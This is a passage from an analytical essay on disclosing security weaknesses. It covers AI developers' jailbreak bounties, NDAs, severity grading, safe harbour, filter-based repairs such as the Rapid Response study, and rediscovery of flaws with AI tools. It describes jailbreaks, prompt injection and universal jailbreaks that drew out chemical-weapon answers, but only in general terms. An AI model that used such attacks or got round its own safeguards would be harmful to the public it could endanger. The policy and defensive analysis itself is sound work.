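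The last group is less hostile than the label "restrictive" implies. Almost all of these vendors have no channel for reporting any kind of flaw, which may reflect youth and neglect more than a decision about AI. Vendors whose policies are silent on AI may also be more welcoming than those policies suggest. For example, the policy for the coding tool Cursor never mentioned AI weaknesses, but its maker fixed one that let hidden instructions run code on a user's machine.

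The companies that make models did better than average. About half of them mentioned AI weaknesses, and only 8% had no channel, compared with 68% of vendors of data science platforms. Of the policies that mentioned AI, 67% included a safe harbour, while 18% of other policies did. A researcher who reports a weakness to a large developer is therefore more likely to have some legal protection than one who reports it to the small firm that built the shop's assistant.

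Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be infeasible to prevent fully. OpenAI, which also excluded them, said that problems with its models did not suit a bug bounty because they were not standalone flaws that it could fix directly. Google's first reason is sound if the worry is one customer reading another's data, but it is much weaker if the user wants help with a weapon, because the victims are then outside the session.

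Piao and colleagues studied vendors' written policies, which can differ from how vendors handle reports, and couldn't see the terms of private programmes. The policies also change quickly. The researchers used archived web pages to identify 205 changes concerning AI between 2018 and August 2025, and at least twenty companies made such changes in 2024.

### Non-disclosure agreements and self-graded severity

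Barton-Cooper and Gleave looked at the leading developers a year later, in August 2026, and concluded that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report a jailbreak. Google and Meta excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, although Piao and colleagues had classed both among the nine most encouraging vendors. Both findings can be true, because a company can welcome reports of stolen data or hijacked agents and still refuse reports of jailbreaks.

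Google directs people to the feedback buttons in its products, arguing that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons, they could flag a bad answer but had nowhere to describe the method that produced it, and they received no acknowledgement after clicking thumbs-down. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, asks people to report model problems by email. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent that address evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted answers about a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

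OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but researchers must apply and sign an NDA. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to reveal jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them. OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. It is unclear whether someone who reports a jailbreak to one company may warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

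Early publication could help someone misuse the model, so companies have a good reason to require silence at first, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept. That reason mostly disappears once the developer fixes the weakness, at least for a general description of the problem. Until then, an embargo protects the public as well as a permanent NDA does. After the fix, the NDA mainly prevents customers and governments from learning how often the safeguards fail and how long repairs take.

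Developers also grade the severity of the jailbreaks they receive. Anthropic tells applicants to its jailbreak bounty that it decides awards at its discretion, using an internal rubric. A company that advertises how well its model resists attack has a reason to give a successful attack a low grade. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, and he reports that even with these contacts, developers dispute the severity of his findings and set their own timetables for repairs. These complaints come from people who would benefit from better terms, and they don't include a count of the reports companies have downgraded. But the companies could easily answer them by publishing their rubrics.

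Fear of lawsuits may make developers less willing to acknowledge reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a risk could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. They suggest that this may partly explain unanswered emails, though understaffed safety teams could also explain them.

The two authors want four changes that developers could make immediately:

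- NDAs should let researchers notify governments and any other developer whose models share the weakness.
- Each developer should publish its severity rubric and ideally let an independent expert hear appeals. If a company overrules the expert, its leaders should have to approve the decision and count it in published statistics.
- Reporting programmes should stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm. Some now run for only a month or two and accept attacks on a single product.
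- Developers should regularly share jailbreaks and defences with one another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has already arranged an agreement for this among its members.

In the longer term they want an independent clearing house. It would do much of what the 34 authors ask of a coordination centre, but also grade each jailbreak, pay finders from a fund supplied by the developers, and publish how long each company takes to fix weaknesses. It would check the identity of everyone who submits a report, whereas FLARE-AI lets people stay anonymous. Identity checks make sense if the clearing house will send researchers dangerous material, but they could discourage someone who broke a developer's terms of service to find a weakness. Relying on developers for money could also make the clearing house less independent when it has to give one of them a bad grade.

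Some programmes had already become more open. By May 2026, Anthropic had moved its unpaid disclosure programme for ordinary security flaws into a bug bounty. In the rules for its general bounty, Anthropic said it fully supported researchers' right to publish, but told them to reveal nothing until it had confirmed in writing that they could. It therefore kept the control over timing that CERT/CC's 45-day limit was designed to take from vendors. Anthropic later opened a separate channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of its model Claude Fable 5. This channel requires no NDA and allows researchers to warn other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave credit outside pressure for that openness, and would like the same terms for jailbreaks involving biological and chemical weapons.

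### Safe harbour in the law

Researchers who test a model for harmful answers usually break its terms of use. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a company's safe harbour may not protect them if its policy excludes jailbreaks. A statute could protect researchers whatever the company's policy. Disclose.io (2026), in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, examined ten bills from seven American states. Four of the bills had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. None of the ten bills contained a safe harbour for good-faith security research that uses an advanced model.

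The bills require large developers to assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they create no new offences for people who test systems. Disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection of security research, expects the bills to affect researchers indirectly. A developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has another reason to refuse any request that resembles hacking, including one from a professional with permission to test a client's network. Disclose.io acknowledges that this is an inference about how companies will behave. Developers were already refusing such requests before the bills existed, and the catastrophes the bills describe are far larger than anything an ordinary security test could cause.

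Connecticut's law partly avoids the problem by defining a cyberattack as access without authorisation, or beyond what the owner authorised. An authorised test is therefore not a cyberattack under the law, though a developer can still refuse to help with it. The definition protects people who test the AI model itself less, because the developer's terms determine what they may do.

Governments have put more effort into advice than into legal protection. *Policy Pulse* reported that in July 2026 agencies from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Japan jointly published guidance for companies on running a disclosure programme, including wording for a safe harbour. Companies can ignore this guidance, but researchers have some leverage. Transluce reserves the right to publish without warning when a developer offers no safe harbour or has repeatedly retaliated against researchers.

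## Can a published weakness be repaired?

People who want a weakness disclosed, whether immediately or after a delay, usually expect someone to repair it. That is reasonable for ordinary software but less so for a trained model, and for some kinds of misuse there is nothing to repair.

### Removing a flaw from a program

A website that looks up customers' orders in a database may combine a command with whatever the visitor typed and send the result to the database. If the programmer was careless, the database can interpret part of the visitor's text as a command, and a stranger may be able to read or change everything in the database. Programmers call this SQL injection, after the language of database commands. They can repair it by sending the command and the visitor's text separately. David C explains that the database then can't interpret the text as a command, whatever the visitor types.

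A programmer can find the faulty lines, rewrite them, and check the repair by trying the same attack again. The repair then protects every visitor to the website or, if the program runs on customers' own machines, everyone who installs the corrected version.

Even an exact repair can take a long time to spread. People first described SQL injection in the 1990s, and David C puts its peak at around 2010, when many websites relied on databases and few had protected them. It became rare only after about a decade of break-ins led to better default settings. Anyone could read about the flaw during those years, so publication alone did not get it repaired.

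### Reducing a weakness in a model

A model's behaviour comes from billions of weights, and each weight contributes to answers on many subjects. Engineers generally can't pick out the weights responsible for one jailbreak and correct them without affecting anything else. Instead, they train the model further on examples of the jailbreak, paired with the refusals it should have given. This changes many weights slightly and makes the model more likely to refuse requests that resemble the examples. A jailbreak that looks different may still work. The training can also change answers to unrelated questions, so the developer has to test the whole model again. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published Lohn and Hoffman's report, warns that repairs to machine learning systems often fix only part of the weakness, and that they can be expensive or make the system perform worse.

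A developer can also add a filter, a separate program that checks users' requests or the model's answers. Filters are easier to replace because the main model doesn't have to change. But many filters are also trained on examples, so they too have difficulty with unfamiliar attacks. A list of forbidden phrases does no better because, as David C points out, there are endless ways to reword an attack.

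Confirming that a repair has worked is also hard, because a model's answers vary. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* describes staff trying to reproduce a reported problem without knowing whether the report is wrong or the problem occurs only once in a hundred attempts. If a jailbreak works once in a hundred attempts, an unrepaired model will still pass 100 tests in a row about 37% of the time. The developer would need about 300 clean tests to reduce that chance to 5%.

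Sometimes a change to the software around the model can repair the weakness exactly. If the shop's system issues no voucher until a person approves it, nothing written in a receipt can change that rule. David C recommends relying on fixed limits like this one rather than on keeping malicious text away from the model. Such limits don't help when the answer itself is harmful, as with instructions for making a weapon, because the model can cause the harm without taking any further action.

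### Master keys

In a building with master-keyed locks, each tenant's key opens one door and the manager's key opens them all. In January 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Labs, announced that anyone with one tenant's key and access to its lock could cheaply make the master key without leaving a trace.

The fact sheet *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* (Blaze, 2003) said that the only complete and simple remedy was to replace the system with locks that had no master key. Owners could reduce the risk by dividing a large building into several smaller systems, so that a copied master key would open fewer doors. A few lock designs resisted the attack but were not widely sold. Owners could also buy locks whose blank keys were supposed to be hard to get, though Blaze thought this often gave only the appearance of protection.

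According to *Master Key Copying Revealed*, a *New York Times* report (Schwartz, 2003), computer owners could often fix a software flaw by downloading a patch, but somebody had to change most locks by hand, one at a time. Lloyd Seliber, who taught locksmiths for the lock company Schlage, told Schwartz that making extra keys harder to cut would add only 1 to 2% to the cost of each door. Builders often chose the cheaper option anyway. The 1 to 2% figure comes from Schlage's advice to architects and builders, so it is a poor guide to the cost of replacing every lock in an occupied building.

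In *Keep it secret, stupid!* (Blaze, 2003), Blaze reported that most of the letters he received from furious locksmiths called him a moron for announcing what everyone already knew and also irresponsible for publishing something so dangerous. A few added that the method couldn't work. The first two complaints are more consistent than Blaze allowed, because a technique that a whole trade knows can still be new to most burglars. Seliber was already teaching this one to locksmiths, while Marc Weber Tobias, a lock expert who advised the police, said that security managers had never heard of it.

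The weakness was also news to customers. Blaze had heard that the industry had known of it for more than fifty years without warning them. He blamed the poor sales of safer designs on buyers' ignorance of the risk. Sassaman (2003), in *Master Key Copying Revealed (Matt Blaze of ATT Labs)*, wrote that the prevailing view in physical security was that users are not the best judges of the threats they face. This view has some merit, since an office with little worth stealing may not need better locks, but its owner can't sensibly decide to accept a risk that nobody has mentioned.

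Blaze had first shared his findings privately with locksmiths, police and security specialists, starting in the autumn of 2002. A copy then leaked onto the internet, and he decided that a public warning would do more good than harm. The months of private sharing produced no general repair, and were probably too short to produce one. These accounts all date from January 2003, so they don't cover how many owners later changed their locks. The warning was probably most useful to people who had not yet bought locks.

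### Blocking a jailbreak from one example

Google doubts that anyone can fully prevent jailbreaks, and its staff wrote in 2024 that a single model may have an infinite number of them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote the company as saying that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", but they dispute this because some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

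*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) starts from the view that no defence stops every attack, and notes that people publicly broke some of the best defences within hours of their release. It therefore proposes that developers watch for new jailbreaks and respond to each type as it appears.

The developer starts with at least one jailbreak that has worked. A language model then writes many variations on it, aimed at different harmful requests. The developer uses the original, the variations and harmless requests to train a filter that checks what users type. Peng and colleagues tried this with six types of jailbreak on three models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight models. They generated up to 1,000 variations for each type and compared five ways of using them, of which retraining the filter worked best.

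After the filter had seen one example of each type of attack, new attacks of the same types succeeded 99.6% less often on average. Peng and colleagues also tested altered versions of each type, to imitate attackers who adapt, and these succeeded 93.6% less often. Across both sets of attacks, the success rate was 12% when the filter learned only from the original examples and about 1.3% when it had the full set of variations on those examples.

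A 1.3% success rate is low, but attackers can try again. If every attempt had an independent 1.3% chance of success, 100 attempts would give an attacker a 73% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows why a developer also needs to notice people who keep trying.

The experiment has other limits. Peng and colleagues chose the altered attacks in advance, and they acknowledge that attackers who knew about the defence might design something to get around it. They also assume that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. If a single answer is enough to cause serious harm, a filter that learns from the first successful jailbreak can't prevent that harm. The tests used a benchmark and models available in 2024, so they don't show how fast a company could retrain and release a filter for a service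 with millions of users. Anthropic helped to fund the lead author, and staff at Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, helped with the computing. The code is public, though, so others can check the results.

The experiment supports Gleave's claim that a developer can sometimes make a known type of jailbreak much less useful without waiting for a complete solution, though Google is probably right that nobody can remove every jailbreak from a model. The defence needs an example of the attack, so a company that wants to respond quickly should want detailed reports, even if it doesn't pay for them.

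Google's feedback buttons record details such as the model version, according to the company's *How we're securing the AI frontier*. They give users no place to describe the method that produced a bad answer, and that method matters more than those details to someone training a filter.

Both Google and OpenAI prefer to pay for weaknesses that resemble software flaws. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google's top reward was for attacks that change a victim's account or data. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* excludes jailbreaks but may reward other flaws that have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Retraining a filter can be a useful response to a jailbreak, but it leaves no clear point at which the problem is fixed, so jailbreaks fit these programmes badly.

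### The cost of a broader filter

A developer can stop more jailbreaks by making a filter stricter, but the filter will also refuse more legitimate requests. Harmless requests usually far outnumber harmful ones, so even a tiny error rate affects many people. Suppose a service receives 10 million harmless requests and 1,000 jailbreak attempts a day. A stricter filter that stops 900 of the attempts but wrongly refuses 0.1% of the harmless requests will turn away 10,000 legitimate requests. That may be worthwhile if the attacks could help someone make a biological weapon, but it clearly isn't if they produce rude jokes. Anthropic had to make a similar trade-off when it added a filter to its model Claude Fable 5.

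All five methods that Peng and colleagues tested increased refusals of harmless requests, though retraining the filter did so only slightly. The tests probably understated the increase. The harmless requests came from a collection of real conversations that its makers had screened for inappropriate content. This screening would have removed many borderline requests, such as a nurse's question about a fatal dose or a programmer's question about an attack. The researchers also trained the filter on requests from the same collection, which they acknowledge may partly explain its low refusal rate.

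The three repairs compare as follows.

| | Database flaw in a website | Master-keyed locks | Jailbreak of a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must act** | The site's programmers | Each building's owner | The developer |
| **How long it takes** | Often weeks for one program, but many years across the web | Until somebody has changed every lock by hand | Disputed: Google expects long-term work, Gleave a faster response to known types |
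| **What it costs** | Programmers' time | New locks, and often the convenience of a master key | Training, testing and some refusals of legitimate requests |
| **What remains** | The same flaw on sites that have not repaired it | Every vulnerable lock that owners keep | Some variations, and types of jailbreak the developer has not seen |

### Copies that nobody can recall

The last column assumes that the model runs on the developer's servers, where a new filter covers every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version but can't delete or change the copies people have already downloaded. The filter is often a separate program, and whoever runs the model can leave it out. Two of the three models in the *Rapid Response* experiment were open-weight, and the filter protected them only because the researchers ran it alongside them.

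Old software has a similar problem, since nobody can force the owner of an old computer to install a patch. CSET compares machine learning systems that vendors can't or won't repair to unsupported software such as Windows XP, which leaves more of the work to users. But people running old software are usually the ones at risk, so they have a reason to replace it, whereas someone using an open-weight model to plan a crime wants the old copy because its safeguards are weak.

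Whether a warning about an open-weight model helps depends on who runs the model. A shop that uses one for its assistant can respond to news of prompt injection by limiting what the assistant may do. But news of a jailbreak doesn't stop a criminal from misusing their own copy of the same model. The developer's best chance to prevent that misuse is before it releases the weights.

### Habits that no patch reaches

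Some misuse doesn't depend on a weakness in any computer system. Shevlane and Dafoe distinguish between digital, physical and social systems, and think digital ones are generally the easiest to repair on a large scale. AI can interfere with social systems by doing things people used to assume only a person could do, such as speaking in a familiar voice. The telephone fraud that used a company head's faked voice was one example.

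Computer security has never fully solved this kind of problem either. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that getting people to use safe passwords is still hard. They also criticise the idea, common in computer security, that disclosure empowers users to decide for themselves. Disclosure does little for people who learn of a danger they have no good way to avoid.

An organisation can still change its own rules. After hearing about the faked voice, a company could require a second person to approve large payments, and its staff wouldn't need to know how the imitation worked. Families and small charities have fewer such procedures, and a public warning can't create them.

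### Which repairs need publication

Publication helps most when many people have to act, nobody can contact them all privately, and each of them can do something useful. These conditions hold for SQL injection and for prompt injection in assistants like the shop's. For both, a description of the type of weakness is usually enough for programmers to limit the damage, so publishing a working attack adds less. The conditions partly hold for master keys, where a warning can change what people buy next even if they keep their current locks.

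Only a few companies can repair a jailbreak of a hosted model, and they need its exact text, which the public should probably not have. A private report can give them nearly everything they need, provided they read it and the finder is allowed to send it to every affected developer. Publishing the text would help with the repair mainly if a company ignored the report or the finder couldn't tell which other companies to warn.

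In the earlier model, r (the share of systems that owners repair because of publication) is close to zero when the system is an open-weight AI model held by people who want to misuse it. Publishing a general account of the weakness can still help the developer's customers, and gives regulators and other developers evidence to consider before anyone releases the next set of weights.

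## Do attackers find the same weaknesses without being told?

The other unknown in the earlier model is q, the chance that attackers learn of a weakness that nobody has published. Researchers can rarely watch criminals search for flaws, so they usually count how often a second person independently finds a flaw that someone else already knows about, which is called rediscovery. The main counts concern ordinary software and end in 2017, before language models could do any of the searching. They are dated, but they show what rate of rediscovery people thought was normal when they set today's disclosure deadlines.

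### Counts from before AI tools

The most sceptical answer came in 2004 from Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* Suppose someone finds a flaw and tells nobody. It does no harm unless a malicious person finds it too, which happens with probability p. In that case users suffer a period of secret attacks, at a cost C₁, and then the public attacks that follow once the flaw comes out, at a cost C₂. If the finder publishes instead, users avoid the secret attacks but certainly suffer the public ones, because many owners patch late. Publishing therefore reduces the harm only if

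p(C₁ + C₂) > C₂

If secret attacks do a quarter as much damage as public ones, p has to exceed 80%. This is the earlier comparison between q and 1 − r, expressed in terms of damage.

To estimate p, the chance that someone else finds the same flaw, Rescorla took 1,391 flaws from an American government database and calculated how old each was when it was reported. If finders were using up a limited stock of flaws, they should have found fewer as the software aged. He saw no clear decline in any of the four programs he examined closely, including Windows NT 4.0. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, finds declined clearly only for those from 1999. If the stock is practically endless, two people will hardly ever find the same flaw.

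He also pooled all the data, ignoring a bias that exaggerated the decline, and got a curve on which half of the flaws are found within about three years, or a roughly 22% chance of discovery per flaw in any one year. His data therefore fit almost any annual rate between zero and 22%, a wide range given that the whole question depends on this rate. There is also some evidence that discoveries became rarer over time in OpenBSD, another operating system.

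Rescorla thought that not publishing might be better even if someone would eventually find every flaw, because most people would rather suffer a given harm later than now. If people discount future harm by 3% a year, publishing is worthwhile only when discovery by a criminal does at least 12% more harm than discovery by an honest researcher. He doubted that the difference was that large, since victims tend to notice attacks and alert others. He limited the argument to new examples of familiar kinds of flaw, and accepted that research into new kinds could well be worthwhile.

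Rescorla's estimate assumes that people find flaws in random order. Thor Lancelot Simon objected on a mailing list in June 2004 that, in his experience, the bugs he found were the ones others were likely to find, because people trained in the same field think in similar ways. Rescorla (2004) replied that independent rediscovery was an open question that needed more study. He had already conceded in his paper that several people may find the obvious flaws while a large number of others remain undiscovered.

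Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, describe an early count by Andy Ozment, who found that just under 8% of the flaws in Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 were credited to more than one finder. Herr and colleagues then did a larger count, using 2,679 records of mostly serious flaws in four open-source products. They counted a rediscovery when two different parties had reported the same flaw, and found 340, or 12.7%. The rate was 21.9% for Android, 14% for Firefox, 10.8% for Chrome and 3.5% for OpenSSL, a program that encrypts internet traffic.

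Schneier had campaigned for full disclosure, so he had some reason to want a high rate. But the team lowered its first estimates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points, partly because Google's automatic testing software had filed some of Chrome's duplicates.

Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied 207 exploits, using information from a private group that had mostly kept the underlying flaws to itself between 2002 and 2016. Outsiders found and made public 5.76% of those flaws in a typical year, under 1% in a typical 90 days, and 40% over the whole 14 years. The average exploit stayed useful for 6.9 years, although a quarter lasted no more than about 18 months.

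| | Found again within three months | Found again within a year |
|---|---|---|
| **Android** (Herr and colleagues) | 20.2% | 21.9% |
| **Chrome** (Herr and colleagues) | 9.5% | 10.2% |
| **Private collection** (Ablon and Bogart) | 0.87% | 5.76% |

### Why the rates differ

Much of the gap comes from how each study defines a second finder. Herr and colleagues include anyone who reports the flaw to its vendor. Ablon and Bogart include only discoveries that became public, so their figures would miss a foreign intelligence agency that found one of the 207 flaws and kept it secret. They acknowledge that counting such discoveries would require knowing which flaws other private groups hold. Their 5.76% is therefore better read as a minimum for the chance that somebody else knows about a flaw.

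The two teams also studied different flaws. Ablon and Bogart suggest that people who build exploits for private use look for different things and use different methods from people who report flaws publicly. Someone who reads code by hand may find a flaw that automatic testing would never reach. The people reporting flaws in Chrome and Android often used similar tools on very popular programs, and rewards attracted more people to the work.

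Once a flaw is public, nobody gains much by reporting it again, so Herr and colleagues could see rediscoveries only between the first report and the patch. A project that patches within a week will appear to have few. Other rediscoveries are missing from the records. In 2014 two teams found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other after it had been in the code for years, yet OpenSSL's records credit only one of them. But some people report the same flaw under several names to collect more than one reward, which inflates the count.

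Neither study counted attackers. Most of the second finders reported what they found, and criminals may be better or worse at finding the same flaws. But the figures suggest that a delay of about 90 days, the limit Google's Project Zero chose, was a reasonable risk. Even if every second finder of an Android flaw had been a criminal, the chance of a criminal finding a given flaw within three months would have been about 20%, well below the 44% at which delay stopped being worthwhile in the earlier example.

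### Eleven reports and a thirty-minute exploit

Himanshu Anand, an analyst at the internet company Cloudflare, argues that those odds no longer apply. In April 2026 he reported a serious flaw in an online shop that let customers pay nothing for their orders. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the vendor told him he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. Anand also quotes someone who sorts incoming reports, who says that after one person finds a flaw with an AI tool, waves of nearly identical reports arrive within days. Anand asks how many others found the shop's flaw and said nothing, if ten honest people had already reported it.

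Eleven reports don't prove that AI was responsible. One flaw in the records that Herr and colleagues collected had 11 duplicate reports, years before such AI tools existed. Many testers would also look for a mistake like a checkout that charges nothing. The remark about waves of reports is better evidence of a change because it covers many flaws, though it is one person's impression.

His second case concerns React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. After its maintainers released several security patches, Anand downloaded the code changes and, with a language model's help, had a working exploit 30 minutes later. The Decoder says this used to take experienced people days. The private group that Ablon and Bogart studied took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a finished exploit. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the group started from flaws it had found itself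 and was building tools for serious use.

In this second case, the patch showed Anand where to look, so it isn't rediscovery. Rescorla had already mentioned rumours that criminals studied patches in this way. But if the work now takes half an hour, releasing a patch for open-source software is close to publishing the flaw. A developer that doesn't describe what it has fixed protects users only from people who don't compare the old code with the new.

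### Copy Fail and Dirty Frag

Linux runs a large share of the world's servers. Its core, the kernel, reaches users through many distributions, which different organisations assemble and maintain. Each distribution has to release its own patch, and an embargo lets the organisations prepare together.

The Decoder reports that in late April 2026 a team called Xint Code published Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that could give an attacker complete control of a machine. The flaw affected nearly every distribution going back to 2017, and an AI scan had found it in about an hour. Within days, Iranian attackers were using the flaw to take over servers.

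About a week after Copy Fail, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim disclosed a second flaw, Dirty Frag. Kim had agreed on a five-day embargo with the distributions, but it lasted a few hours because other people had independently found and published the same class of flaw. No distribution had a patch ready when the details began to circulate, and within 24 hours Microsoft's security staff confirmed that attackers were using the flaw.

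Copy Fail seems to have stayed out of public view for about nine years, which fits Ablon and Bogart's finding that some flaws last a long time. The attacks came after publication, so they don't show that the attackers would have found the flaw unaided. If anything, they support Culp's complaint that publication arms attackers.

Dirty Frag was rediscovered faster than any embargo could allow for, though this may not have been a coincidence. Herr and colleagues point out that researchers look for flaws where others have recently found them, so finds that look independent may share a cause. The publicity around Copy Fail could have drawn many people to the Linux kernel that week. If so, embargoes are weakest just after someone has published a similar flaw, and the five-day failure is weaker evidence about flaws in software that isn't attracting such attention.

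Anand's examples, which include the Linux flaws, show that someone else can find the same flaw within hours, which an average annual rate doesn't reflect. But they are a handful of cases chosen to support an argument, which isn't enough to justify The Decoder's conclusion that the assumptions behind a 90-day wait no longer hold.

### More searchers with the same tools

AI tools let more people search for flaws, which raises the chance that somebody succeeds. If 20 teams examine a program during an embargo, and each has an independent 1% chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is about 18%. With 200 teams, it is about 87%.

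But the teams aren't independent if most of them use the same few models. If a model finds a flaw, many of its users find it in the same week, and if the model misses it, perhaps none of them do. Simon said in 2004 that experts think alike, and people who ask the same model the same question have even more in common. This would explain the waves of identical reports. It would also make an average rate of little use to a maintainer, because some flaws are found by a dozen people within days and others go unfound for years.

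Open-source maintainers were already arguing about what to do. On 28 April 2026 Jeremy Stanley wrote to oss-security, a public mailing list, that his projects faced a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from people using language models. He was tempted to assume that others could trivially find any flaw a model had found, and to stop handling such flaws under embargo. He also worried that AI companies train their models on what users type, so a maintainer who asked a chatbot for help with a secret flaw might expose it to other users. He therefore thought nobody should use one to write the patch or the advisory during an embargo.

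Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied the same day. He wasn't very worried about training, because the lists allow an embargo of at most 14 days and training a large model takes much longer. His main objection was that searches differ greatly in cost. One person may have run a small free model on a desktop computer, which thousands of others could do the next day, while Anthropic may have spent tens of thousands of dollars on a single search that few attackers could afford.

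Dahlman also thought that abandoning embargoes would slow repairs. Language models have made it easier to find and report flaws, but he had not seen them improve as much at writing secure code, so the repair work piles up. If every report became public immediately, maintainers would have to drop their other work for each one. He wanted to reserve such interruptions for real emergencies.

This last argument is about maintainers' time, and it holds whether or not attackers know of the flaw. It doesn't help users whose machines criminals are already attacking. The distinction between hard and easy searches is more useful because a maintainer can test it. After receiving a report, they could run a widely available model on the same code. If the model finds the flaw in an hour, attackers can find it too, and a long embargo makes little sense. If it finds nothing after many attempts, the maintainer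 probably has more time to fix the flaw.

A flaw that is hard to find can become easier to find. The first search takes so much work partly because it covers all the places where there is no flaw, and a rumour about which component to examine spares a second searcher most of that work. Cheap models also improve. A free model may be able to find by autumn a flaw that only the best model could find in April, so even a flaw that was hard to find needs a deadline.

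### OpenAI's five stages

In October 2026 OpenAI proposed a process for critical flaws in widely used software, based on its two-month response to flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes five stages:

1. The software's maintainers, the finders and a few technical partners confirm the flaw and build a fix. They also ask the most capable models to look for ways around it and for related flaws.
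2. Organisations that need time to prepare get early notice. For example, a distributor may have to adapt the fix to an older version, and a hosting company may want to test a temporary defence.
3. Governments join. For PHP these included the American cyber agency CISA and the White House's new Super Intelligence Force.
4. Once the plans for the fix and the announcement are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
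5. After the patch is out, those involved publish guidance and keep helping people to install it.

Which organisations hear early depends on whether they protect others, how much time they need, and whether they can keep a secret. Each recipient gets only what its job requires, which can range from the traces an attack leaves in network records to a working exploit. The maintainers have the final say. They would reconsider the timetable if attackers started using the flaw, if a leak or a patch revealed it, or if repair delays put users at greater risk.

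In the PHP case, the security firm Calif found one of the flaws with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, and another firm, Wiz, independently found and reported both. The rediscovery of Dirty Frag forced that flaw into the open, but Wiz's discovery didn't do the same to the PHP flaw, because Wiz reported what it had found. A second finder who contacts the maintainers can join the embargo. The danger is a second finder who publishes, sells or uses the flaw, which is another reason to make reporting easy and to answer people who report.

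OpenAI wants longer preparation than Anand would accept, and each stage adds people who could leak the secret. Dahlman advised assuming that anyone who receives such information might pass it on. The plan handles rediscovery mainly by having responders change the timetable when something goes wrong, and OpenAI has asked maintainers and operators how long the secrecy should last. OpenAI expects the number of weaknesses found to rise sharply within months. It also sells the models that find them, so it gains if people see the results as manageable. But the plan at least ties the time available to the gap between the best models and those attackers can get.

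### Do people rediscover jailbreaks?

The software figures are a fair guide to the many ordinary software flaws in AI products. They can't be applied directly to jailbreaks, because none of these studies covered jailbreaks and it is less clear what counts as finding "the same" one.

Ablon and Bogart offer two explanations for the low rate of rediscovery they found. Flaws may be very hard to find, in which case secrecy works. Or they may be so plentiful that two searchers seldom find the same one, and an attacker who misses the one kept secret will find another. Jailbreaks look more like the second case, since Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported many universal ones in two leading models.

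Suppose a model has 200 working jailbreaks and an attacker finds five of them at random. The chance that those five include one particular jailbreak is 2.5%. Someone who measured rediscovery by exact text would conclude that a secret jailbreak is very unlikely to be rediscovered, even though the attacker already has five that work. Now suppose the 200 fall evenly into ten families, each based on a different trick. The chance that the attacker has found at least one from a given family is about 41%. The measured rediscovery rate therefore depends heavily on whether the researcher counts exact texts or underlying tricks.

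The second count is usually more relevant to a developer, because a filter trained on a few examples can block most of a family, as the *Rapid Response* experiment found. It also suggests that a private report is more useful to a developer than the 2.5% implies, because it can help protect the model against people who have found the same trick in a different form.

Developers that run jailbreak bounties could measure this by sorting the reports they receive into families and counting how often a second person independently reports a family they already know, much as Herr and colleagues did with browser flaws. The confidentiality agreements they ask researchers to sign don't prevent a company from publishing its own totals, and those totals wouldn't reveal how any jailbreak works.

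## Does publication speed up repairs more than attacks?

Heiser complained in 2001 that neither side of the disclosure dispute had asked an economist to check its claims. Within a few years, a group at Carnegie Mellon University was checking those claims by measuring how much sooner vendors patch a flaw that is public, which mattered most to Schneier, and how many attacks follow publication, which mattered most to Culp.

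### Vendors' patching times

The main study of vendors is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010). An earlier version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq. It estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that immediate publication brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

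The 137% measures the increase in how quickly vendors release patches, not in the share of flaws they eventually fix. If a vendor has a 2% chance of releasing a patch on any given day while the flaw is private, the chance rises to about 4.7% once the flaw is public. Half of such patches would then arrive within about 14 days instead of 34. Vendors also patched faster when the flaw was severe and slower when CERT/CC wasn't handling it. A good coordinator may therefore achieve some of the same speedup without publishing anything.

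The group released its data, and Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) re-analysed the part covering flaws from 2001 to 2003. In the raw figures, vendors fixed privately reported flaws sooner than public ones. The blog suggests that people tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and that vendors fixed those first. If so, the raw figures make private reporting look better than it is.

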